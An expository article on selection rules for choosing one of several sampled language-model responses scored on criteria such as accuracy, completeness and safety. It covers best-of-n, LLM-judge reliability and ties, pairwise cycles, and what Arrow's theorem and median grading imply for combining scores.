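# Choosing one output from several sampled model responses scored on multiple criteria

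## The selection problem and a worked example

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and it usually gives different replies when sent the same prompt several times. Developers use this variation by sampling many replies, scoring them and keeping one. If each reply has a single score, they can simply keep the one with the highest. The choice is harder when replies are scored on several criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and safety, because the most accurate reply may not be the safest. Developers then need a rule for deciding which reply the user gets, and choosing that rule draws on voting theory and measurement theory as well as machine learning.

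### Why the same prompt gives different responses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the developer chooses:

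$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits 2 and 1. At $T=1$, the first has a probability of about 73%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 88%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 62%. Each token also changes the probabilities of everything after it, so two replies that differ in the first sentence can end up disagreeing on substance. Some decoding schemes sample only from the most probable tokens. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), this limits the risk of bizarre words while still allowing variety.

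Replies to the same prompt often differ a little even at a temperature of zero, where the model should choose the most likely token every time. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the log probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages. They attribute such fluctuations to the other requests a server processes in the same batch and to differences in the service's software and hardware. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concluded that the primary cause is varying server load, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025).

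This accidental variation is a poor basis for selection because it is small and nobody controls it. Chauvin and colleagues note that at temperatures above zero, the deliberate randomness far outweighs it. Drawing several responses helps only if they differ, as *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) points out, and temperature normally creates those differences. Some questions do best with nearly deterministic output, and others with more exploration.

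### The task in symbols

Let $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ be the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt $x$. The task begins with $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$, drawn independently from that distribution. The distribution is the same for every draw because the model, prompt and settings don't change. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) states both assumptions, independence and a common distribution. If a developer mixed several temperatures, the draws would still be independent but would no longer share a distribution. However, *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* reports that using a single temperature remains the dominant practice.

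Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of response $i$ on criterion $j$, where there are $k$ criteria. These scores form the score table, with one row per response and one column per criterion. A selection rule takes a score table and returns one response. Many rules compute a combined score for each row, a single number that represents the whole response, and return the response with the highest one. Other rules compare the rows with one another without computing combined scores.

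A score is an estimate of quality and can be wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a true reward $r^*$, which the designer does not know, from an imperfect reward model $\hat{r}$, which the designer can query. The goal is a response with a high $r^*$, but the selection procedure can use only $\hat{r}$. With several criteria, the scores in every column of the table are likewise imperfect estimates.

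### The base case: best-of-n

With one criterion the standard rule is best-of-n: draw $n$ responses and return the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict how good people would find a response, though in mathematics and programming it may measure correctness instead. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y)$$

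where "arg max" means the response at which the score is largest. The method needs no further training of the model that writes the responses. Its price is the cost of generating and scoring $n$ responses where one would otherwise do, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that the gain from each further draw diminishes.

The formula doesn't specify how to break ties. In the experiments of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge gives each response a whole number from 0 to 100, and the earliest response with the top score wins. When responses are drawn independently from one distribution, their order is unrelated to their quality, so this rule amounts to picking at random among the tied responses. Coarse scores can produce ties on most prompts. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges (language models prompted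 to score or compare responses) rate 15,406 candidate answers in five formats. When the judges gave only a yes-or-no verdict, 77–78% of prompts ended with a tie for the top score.

### Where developers use selection

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports an experiment on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% using computing power equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to pick among them. Customers could not use this feature at the time. When it released Claude 4 a few months later, Anthropic described a two-stage rule for its high-compute results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Anthropic sampled several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke the visible tests in the code repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.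 Claude Opus 4 scored 79.4% with this method and 72.5% without it. The rule adds a minimum requirement to plain best-of-n, because the score decides only among attempts that pass the tests.

Commercial products also run several computations at the same time on one prompt, which developers call parallel test-time compute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses this method. Sometimes a person selects the output, as with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which can produce several responses to one task for the user to choose from, according to a post on the company's forum, *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

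The other large use is building training data. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world, the developers drew four candidate reasoning traces per question and required the final answer to pass a correctness check. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4 rated every answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a later version of the dataset, the answer with the highest overall score became the "chosen" example and a random one of the other three became the "rejected" one. The four answers came from different models, so the assumption that they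 share a common distribution fails, but the step from several scores to one winner is the same.

Some pipelines produce one overall score per response instead of a separate score for each criterion. For most of the preference data in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the judge prompt lists usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity, but requires only one rating from 1 to 10. Some trade-off among the six criteria still happens inside the judge, where nobody can inspect or adjust it. With separate scores, whoever designs the selection rule decides how to trade off the criteria.

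### Why majority voting is a different method

Anthropic also tried majority voting in its GPQA experiment, which returns the most common final answer among the samples without using scores. In one version, called self-consistency, the model reasons its way to an answer several times, and the software counts the answers and ignores the reasoning.

Majority voting requires a way to tell that two responses give the same answer. This is trivial for a multiple-choice test, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) remarks, because the answer is a single letter. Numbers are nearly as easy. But three pieces of advice on a household problem will be three different texts, so each gets one vote. Selection by score works in such cases because it doesn't have to match responses with each other, though it does need a usable score. Scoring can also help where both methods apply. On GPQA, Anthropic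 found that the scoring model kept benefiting from more samples after majority voting levelled off.

### Three responses, three criteria

Suppose somebody asks how to get mould off a bathroom wall, and the model answers three times. Response A describes a chemical treatment that works, step by step, but the fumes would be dangerous in a small room. Response B is middling throughout. Response C is correct and careful and leaves out several of the steps. A judge scores each of them from 0 to 10:

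| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The criteria are ordinary ones, such as the factual accuracy, completeness, safety, clarity and tone listed in a judge prompt in *CARE* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of LLM judges.

The least controversial principle for choosing from such a table is to rule out any dominated response, meaning one for which another response scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This would rule out a fourth response with scores of 7, 5 and 6, because C scores higher on accuracy and safety and the same on completeness. However the criteria are weighted, these scores give no reason to prefer the fourth response to C.

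The "better on everything" principle doesn't eliminate A, B or C. A scores higher than both of the others on accuracy and completeness but lower than both on safety. C scores higher than B on accuracy and safety but one point lower on completeness. Any rule that picks one of the three must therefore accept a lower score on some criterion in exchange for a higher score on another.

Three simple rules select three different responses because they trade the criteria off differently. A has the highest average, B has the highest minimum score, and C has the highest product of the three scores. B's win is perhaps the odd one, since B doesn't have the top score on any single criterion. Best-of-n would return A on accuracy alone or completeness alone, and C on safety alone.

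### What the numbers might mean

Whether it makes sense to average or multiply such scores depends on how much information they carry. A 6 can mean several things.

The weakest possibility is that the scores give only an order, like finishing places in a race. The safety scores of 3, 6 and 7 then mean only that C is safer than B and B is safer than A, so replacing them with 1, 2 and 3 would lose no information. Best-of-n on a single criterion needs only the order, because any relabelling that preserves it leaves the same response with the highest score.

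On a stronger kind of scale, the differences between scores mean something too. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is a convention. Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons produce scores of roughly this sort. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A lead of one point gives a probability of about 73%, whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero should be.

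Ratios make sense only when the scale has a true zero, as length and weight do. Completeness would qualify if it were scored as the share of required points a response covers, since covering eight points out of ten is twice as much as covering four. A zero can be meaningful without being a true zero. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), data labelers may reject every candidate, and the reward model gives that option a reward of exactly zero, so a positive reward marks a response as better than rejecting everything. But this zero means "barely acceptable", not an absence of quality. A response with a reward of 2 is twice as far above the threshold as one with a reward of 1, but that doesn't make it twice as good.

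The points so far apply to each criterion separately. Comparing criteria requires a further assumption, comparability, which says that scores on different criteria can be meaningfully compared. The worked example is most open to challenge on this assumption. Kilograms and metres both have true zeros, but it makes no sense to ask whether a table weighs more than it is long. Comparability may concern levels, such as whether C's 5 for completeness is a worse result than B's 6 for safety. It may also concern differences. Moving from A to C gives up one point of accuracy and four of completeness for four points of safety, and someone has to decide whether those points are the same size.

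Giving every criterion the same range from 0 to 10 does not settle any of this, because the range is only a property of the judge's scoring form. It does not even determine how finely the judge discriminates. Gondara and colleagues found that a scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels.

### How the task differs from an election

The table is much like an election, with the criteria as voters and the responses as candidates. The responses rank A, C, B on accuracy; A, B, C on completeness; and C, B, A on safety. We can therefore draw on a large body of theory about the properties of voting rules, but the resemblance is imperfect, and the differences affect how much of that theory applies.

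Much of voting theory deals with rules that discourage voters from misreporting their preferences to get a better result. Criteria have no interests, so this problem doesn't arise with them. A judge can be biased or careless when scoring a criterion, but that is measurement error. Criteria can also be weighted unequally, for example by giving completeness half the weight of safety, without the injustice of giving some citizens half a vote.

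Scores also contain more information than the rankings that voters supply in classical voting theory. They show that A leads C by one point on accuracy and trails it by four on safety, whereas rankings would show only which response is ahead on each criterion. How much those margins mean depends on the scale.

Finally, an election normally has a fixed list of candidates, whereas here the list depends on which responses happen to be sampled. Liu and colleagues draw a similar contrast in their own field between standard ranking models, which compare a fixed collection of items, and language models, which keep generating new ones. The designer has to choose a rule before seeing any of the score tables it will be applied to. Another run of the same prompt might have produced B and C without A, or all three and a fourth response. If the rule's choice between B and C depended on which of those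 happened, it would be hard to defend to the person who wanted to get rid of the mould.

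## Scoring each response on each criterion

One judge supplied all nine scores for the mould replies, but developers can use a different scoring method for each criterion. The main options are automatic checks, reward models and LLM judges. Their scores are on different kinds of scale and are usually less precise than they look.

### Automatic checks

An automatic check is a program that tests for something definite, such as whether a final answer is correct or whether code runs. A single check ranks responses on only two levels, pass and fail, so all the responses that pass are tied. Several checks give the share passed, such as eight out of ten. This share has a true zero, but treating eight passes as twice as good as four assumes that every test matters equally.

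Checks take little compute and normally return the same result every time, but few criteria reduce to something a program can test. A program could look for the words "open a window" in response A, but it couldn't tell whether an open window makes the fumes safe.

### Reward models for single criteria

If people compare pairs of responses on safety alone, a developer can train a safety reward model on their choices, and do the same for other criteria. These models again produce Bradley-Terry scores, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. People agree about a one-point lead in safety as often as they agree about a one-point lead in clarity, but the two leads may not be equally important.

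A newer option, the "decision model", returns a probability for each permitted answer to a rubric question and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two of these against three LLM judges on 5,003 pairings of a text with a criterion. One of them, Jev, scored all the pairings for about six cents, while the LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in only 4 of 27 comparisons. Its probabilities were also well calibrated on yes-or-no criteria, meaning that answers it rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time. Unlike most scores, a calibrated probability means the same thing for every response and prompt.

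### LLM judges with a written rubric

An LLM judge scores responses using a rubric, a written description of each criterion and often of each score level. This is the most flexible method because it can score any criterion a developer can describe. It is safest to use the scores only to rank responses on each criterion, because the difference in quality between a 3 and a 4 may not equal the difference between an 8 and a 9.

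The level of the scores depends heavily on the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 student essays. On Brazilian exam essays marked from 0 to 1000, the average scores of the most lenient and the harshest model were 219 points apart. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points. Yet all 12 models correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant offset does not affect correlation.

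An offset that applies equally to every response doesn't change which one scores highest on a criterion or on average, but it can change the result of other rules. Suppose a developer updates only the safety judge for the mould replies, and every safety score falls by 1.3 points, roughly the same share of the scale as in the Sonnet update. A still has the highest average. But B's lowest score is now 4.7 while C's is still 5, so the rule that picks the highest minimum now chooses C instead of B. Subtracting a constant doesn't always correct the scores, because a judge's harshness can vary with the quality of the response. On two of four English essay sets, Sunkavalli's judges were harsher towards good essays than towards weak ones, and on another set the pattern reversed.

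The rating scale and the level of detail in the prompt can also affect scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points when models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity. When models marked answers as correct or incorrect, more detailed prompts made them up to 28.9 percentage points less lenient but rarely changed their accuracy much.

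LLM judges also score some criteria better than others. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examines whether judges follow a rubric's meaning or fall back on habits about numbers. On a benchmark of summaries, six of seven judges did worst on coherence or relevance and best on consistency. The paper suggests that criteria are more robust when a judge can check them against an external reference. If so, a judge with a cleaning manual should score the accuracy of the mould replies more reliably than their clarity.

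Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar weakness in criteria with ordered levels. On one set of assistant replies, a rule that always gave the same ratings matched the human label 60.0% of the time, and all three LLM judges did worse. Across all seven sets with ordered levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. The judges may have shared a misunderstanding of how the human raters used the levels, but noise in the human labels could also explain this pattern.

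### Scoring one at a time or in pairs

A developer can ask a judge to score each response separately or to pick the better of two. Separate scoring takes $n$ judgments per criterion, and a response's score doesn't depend on which others the model happened to produce. Comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgments per criterion, which is 6 for four responses and 120 for sixteen. But the judge compares the two responses directly and has to choose one, so its choice can show a slight preference that would be lost if it scored both a 7.

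*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how well the two methods select responses. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each prompt. GPT-5 gave each response one overall score from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels that came with the data.

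The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47. Developers often take a figure like this as a sign that a judge is good enough to use, but it mixes two things. Let $S_{x,i}$ be the judge's score for response $i$ to prompt $x$. Landesberg splits it into an average for the prompt and a deviation for the individual response:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

The reference labels can be split the same way. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model, so a judge's scores can correlate fairly well with the labels just by tracking these differences between prompts. Such differences accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the labels. They don't help best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt. When Landesberg correlated the deviations alone, the correlation fell to 0.27.

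To measure what this costs, Landesberg defines recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E[O_{\text{judge}}] - E[O_{\text{random}}]}{E[O_{\text{best}}] - E[O_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $O$ is the reference quality of the response chosen by the judge, at random, or by someone who knows the labels. Suppose four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Choosing at random gives 0.74 on average, and choosing the best gives 0.90. A judge whose picks average 0.82 recovers half of that gain, and a judge that scores all four the same recovers none of it.

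GPT-5 recovered 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, when guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
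| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery stays close to the correlation within a prompt, as expected if scores and true quality within a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. When both are measured in standard deviations from their means, a response's expected quality is $\rho$ times its score. The top-scoring response is therefore, on average, $\rho$ times as far above the mean quality as the best response, so recovery equals $\rho$. GPT-5's recovery of 21.0% is below the 27% that this formula predicts, and Landesberg attributes part of the gap to ties.

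GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in about 67% of pairs and used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. This fits Gondara and colleagues' finding that judges use only a few levels of a long scale.

The study has important limits. It has one author, who took stored scores as given and used them as the reference labels. Only two of the four responses to each prompt came from the same model with the same system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), so the results don't directly describe repeated draws from one distribution. Landesberg also ran a pilot that matches this case more closely, drawing all four responses from Llama 3.3 70B and using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%, a number that could easily be far off because the pilot had just 24 prompts.

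Doubts about the labels matter less because the problem also appeared on 512 mathematics prompts, where answers are simply right or wrong. The correlation within a prompt was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The judge gave each response one overall score, so the study did not measure recovery separately for accuracy, completeness and safety. Developers could measure it for each column of their own tables.

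### Whether pairwise judging does better

Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When GPT-5 compared 3,662 pairs that it had scored equally but that differed in the labels, it almost always chose one response, and it was right 78.5% of the time. The overall figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs matched a normal response with a deliberately unhelpful one.

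Picking the better of two responses is also easier than picking the best of four, and the evidence conflicts on whether pairwise judging helps with the harder task. On 3,741 prompts with four responses each, Landesberg combined the available pairwise verdicts by Borda count, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of these prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. In a stricter test, the judge compared every pair, and recovery was lower than with separate scores, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Pairwise judging also used at least twice as many tokens.

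This result is hard to interpret because GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is far above its 21.0% in the main experiment, and Landesberg doesn't reconcile the two. The strict test is the better match for best-of-n, but it is small. A developer considering pairwise judging should probably test it on the actual task and number of responses before paying for it.

### Cycles in pairwise verdicts

Separate scores always rank the responses, apart from ties, but pairwise verdicts can form a cycle. A judge could prefer A to C because C leaves out steps, C to B because C is more accurate, and B to A because of the fumes. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they give no winner. Pairwise comparison was supposed to remove ties, but if the developer counts wins here, all three responses tie with one each.

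Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical way of counting these cycles. If response $i$ wins $s_i$ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples among $n$ responses is

$$T_n = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2}$$

The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two, and the sum counts those triples. In the cycle above, every $s_i$ is 1, so the sum is 0 and $T_3$ is 1. With a clear order, the wins are 2, 1 and 0, so $T_3$ is 0. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of $T_n$ to its largest possible value, so it is 1 when there are no cycles. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would make a quarter of all triples cyclic on average.

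Even strong judges produce some cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) describes significant inconsistency of this kind in GPT-4 and notes that an earlier attempt to reduce it with six prompt templates helped only a little. Pokharel and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that cycles are more frequent with weaker judges and when the items are close in quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests both widely separated and closely matched models, including two with win rates of 26.5% and 25.6%. Samples from a single model will often be that close. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict may not reduce cycles. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), reasoning made pairwise verdicts more accurate but also more cyclic.

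The absence of cycles doesn't prove that a judge is reliable. Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models rank households for housing aid and patients for emergency care. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across repeated runs. A judge could also be perfectly consistent and still wrong. For selection, only cycles among the top responses matter, because a response that beats all the others is the winner even if the others form a cycle.

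### Reducing ties and noise

The simplest way to reduce ties is to score each response several times and average the scores. On 500 of Landesberg's prompts, GPT-5 gave the top score to more than one response 99% of the time. Averaging five scores cut that to 29%, but raised the share of correct choices only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring every response once, then rescoring only the top two when the lead was small, reached 51.0% with 7.7 judgments per prompt instead of 20.

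Averaging a judge's repeated scores reduces random error but not systematic error. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges met his standard for consistency after one scoring, and the other three needed two. The judges' errors against human marks were still large.

Developers with access to the judge's token probabilities can also get a finer score from a single judgment by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the judge's most likely safety score might be 7 for two responses, with a 60% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 8 for the first, and a 60% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 6 for the second. The means are 7.4 and 6.6, so the responses no longer tie. However, taking a mean assumes that the steps between scores are equal, which doesn't follow from the scores being in order.

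Adding more levels to the scale seems less promising. In Landesberg's analysis, going from 5 levels to 20 raised recovery by about 14 points, but going from 20 levels to a continuous scale raised it only from 54.9% to 57.6% when the underlying noise stayed the same. A rubric with more questions may work better. For example, ten yes-or-no questions about steps in the mould treatment could replace a completeness score. Two responses will still tie if they get the same number of answers right.

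A forum post, *Making LLM Graders Consistent*, takes this idea further. It proposes averaging scores on a dozen or two fixed criteria, and argues that even somewhat arbitrary criteria would make grades more consistent, though not more accurate. The post offers no data, and the benefit depends on the errors being separate. If the errors on $k$ criteria each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the error in the average has variance

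$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

With 12 criteria and independent errors, this is 8% of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 36%.

Using several judges has the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the items Jev got wrong most confidently, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have. A second judge from another company is therefore a weaker check than a judge with independent errors would be.

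Another remedy is calibration, which adjusts the scale of the scores. On a single criterion, calibration that only stretches or shifts the scores can't improve selection, since the highest score stays highest. Landesberg confirmed this in practice, finding that calibration improved the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged. With several criteria, calibration can change which response is selected, because stretching one criterion's scores changes how much that criterion counts in a combined score.

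*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi et al., 2026) addresses a related problem in ranking documents for search queries. Comparing documents within one query gives a fine ordering, but the resulting scores have a different zero and unit for each query. The researchers also asked five yes-or-no questions about every document, ranging from whether its topic is relevant to whether it treats the topic in depth. Because the questions are the same for every query, the researchers could use the answers to stretch and shift each query's scores onto a common scale. This rescaling keeps the order within each query by design, and it raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795.

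The stretching factors varied about threefold between queries. If developers build a criterion's scores from comparisons within each prompt, those scores could also be stretched by different amounts on different prompts. A fixed weight on that criterion would then count for much more on some prompts than on others.

### Whether the criteria are really separate

Separate scores for three criteria are useful only if they contain different information. Research on human raters describes a "halo effect", in which an overall impression influences the scores for individual criteria. In the mould example, if the judge liked A's thoroughness so much that it raised A's safety score from 3 to 6, A would dominate B, and C's lead on safety would shrink from four points to one. A would then have the highest average and product and tie with B for the highest minimum, so the safety scores would no longer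 help rule out a response that could expose someone to fumes.

A high correlation between criteria doesn't prove a halo effect, because good responses are often good in several ways. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove each essay's general quality and each judge's harshness from the scores. What remained still correlated across criteria, at 0.26 on average and between 0.15 and 0.49 for individual judges. It is unclear whether this is worse than for human raters. His planned comparison suggested that judges were at or above the human range, but when he compared judges and people on the same essays and criteria, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

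Sunkavalli also tested asking for each criterion in a separate call. This cut the typical leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory and used cheaper models, but the change is easy to make. It may not make the scores more accurate, however. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their LLM judges both one criterion at a time and on whole rubrics, and reached the same conclusions about accuracy and shared errors either way.

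A judge's overall verdict cannot replace separate scores for each criterion. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that the judges' own criterion scores explained only part of the variation in their overall verdicts, from 74% for GPT-4o-mini down to 10% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, even after allowing for interactions between criteria. The paper treats the remainder as implicit bias, though random noise would also produce some of it. A developer who wants to know how safety affected a choice should score safety in its own call and combine the criterion scores with an explicit rule. The scores will probably still overlap somewhat, and averaging them would then count part of the same impression more than once.

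## What Arrow's impossibility theorem implies for scored responses

A developer with a separate score for each criterion still needs a rule for combining them. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that seems to rule out every satisfactory one. He proved that no method of combining people's rankings of a society's options meets a short list of modest conditions. The proof also works if criteria replace people and responses replace options. How much the theorem matters for selection depends on what information the scores contain beyond their order, and on the variety of score tables the rule has to handle.

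### A cycle among three responses

One simple rule compares responses two at a time and favours whichever scores higher on more criteria. It works on the mould replies, putting A first, C second and B last. But it fails on these three responses:

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Z | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Response Y scores higher than X on completeness and safety, Z scores higher than Y on accuracy and safety, and X scores higher than Z on accuracy and completeness. Each response therefore loses to one of the others on two of the three criteria. If a developer compared two responses and then compared the winner with the third, the result would depend on which two were compared first. Z wins if the developer starts with X and Y, X wins if they start with Y and Z, and Y wins if they start with X and Z.

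The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Each column here puts the three responses in a clear order, and the cycle appears only when the rule combines the columns. A cycle in an LLM judge's pairwise verdicts is different because the verdicts themselves are inconsistent.

Adding the scores makes X the winner by one point. Sums can't cycle, because numbers always have an order. But X wins only because of the sizes of the scores. A developer who knew only how the responses ranked on each criterion would have no basis for choosing among the three, since each has one first place, one second and one third.

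### Arrow's five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), written by the philosopher Michael Morreau, gives the conditions in their standard modern form. With criteria in place of people, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings, with one ranking of the responses for each criterion.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
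- Weak Pareto: a response that ranks strictly higher than another on every criterion also ranks higher overall.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no criterion on which a strict lead always guarantees a higher place overall, whatever the other criteria show.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall comparison of two responses depends only on how those two compare on each criterion.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three responses and a finite number of criteria, two or more. With only two responses, favouring the one that scores higher on more criteria meets all five.

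Three responses can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so with three criteria the first condition requires the rule to handle 13³, or 2,197, combinations of rankings.

Each familiar rule violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. Comparing responses pairwise by majority of criteria can produce a cycle, and choosing on safety alone makes safety a dictator. Borda count violates independence. With two points for first place on a criterion and one for second, mould reply A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. If B's completeness score were 4 instead of 6, B would come last on that criterion. C would then gain a point and tie with A, even though the scores of A and C hadn't changed.

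In this example, only a score changes and the set of responses stays the same. People often confuse this with the closely related problem of adding or removing a response. Arrow himself illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that example does not fit the condition.

Non-dictatorship needs a new justification when the "voters" are criteria, because a criterion can't be treated unfairly. One reason to keep the condition is that a rule that always follows the safety score would accept any loss of accuracy for a tiny gain in safety. *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau, 2013) gives another reason, based on how scientists choose between theories. Scientists who consider only fit to the available data end up with overcomplicated theories that match the errors in the data and predict new data badly. So even someone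 who cares only about accuracy shouldn't rely on a single imperfect measure of it.

A selection rule has to return only one response, so it may not need the full ranking Arrow requires, but weakening that requirement helps less than one would hope. Allan Gibbard showed that if "better than" must still be transitive but "as good as" need not be, any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives special power to some group of criteria. A response counts as better than another if it scores higher on every criterion in the group, and never counts as better if it scores lower on any of them. If the group contains accuracy, completeness and safety, then A, B and C all tie, because none dominates another. The rule would eliminate dominated responses but wouldn't help the developer choose among the rest.

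### Grades in a shared language

Arrow's theorem assumes that rankings are the only input. Grades carry more information than rankings, even when the sizes of the steps between grades are unknown. For example, grading two responses "good" and "acceptable" conveys different information from grading them "good" and "terrible", although the order is the same.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that the extra information in grades is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, provided that his conditions are restated for grades. The comparison of two responses may then depend on their grades and not just on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia demonstrates this with a rule that ranks options by their median grade when the number of graders is odd.

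This rule meets the restated conditions. Grades are ordered, so ranking responses by their medians cannot produce a cycle. If one response has a higher grade than another on every criterion, its median is also higher. Each median depends only on that response's own grades, so the rule satisfies independence. No criterion is a dictator. For example, if response P is good on safety and poor on the other two criteria, while Q is poor on safety and good on the other two, then P's median is poor and Q's is good, so Q wins even though P is better on safety. The same example works with either of the other criteria in place of safety.

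If we treat the scores from 0 to 10 as grades and choose the response with the highest median, X wins with 6, against 5 for both Y and Z. For the mould replies, the medians are 9 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so A wins even though its advice would fill a small bathroom with dangerous fumes. The median rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, but A would still win if its safety score fell from 3 to 0, because the median doesn't depend on how low the worst grade is.

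Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, asks which rules are suitable for choosing among graded scientific theories. He lists eight requirements similar to Arrow's and adapts a proof by Balinski and Laraki to show that infinitely many rules meet them. One family of rules assigns points to each grade and averages the points. Boyer-Kassem objects that the points are arbitrary and that a single mistaken grade always changes the average.

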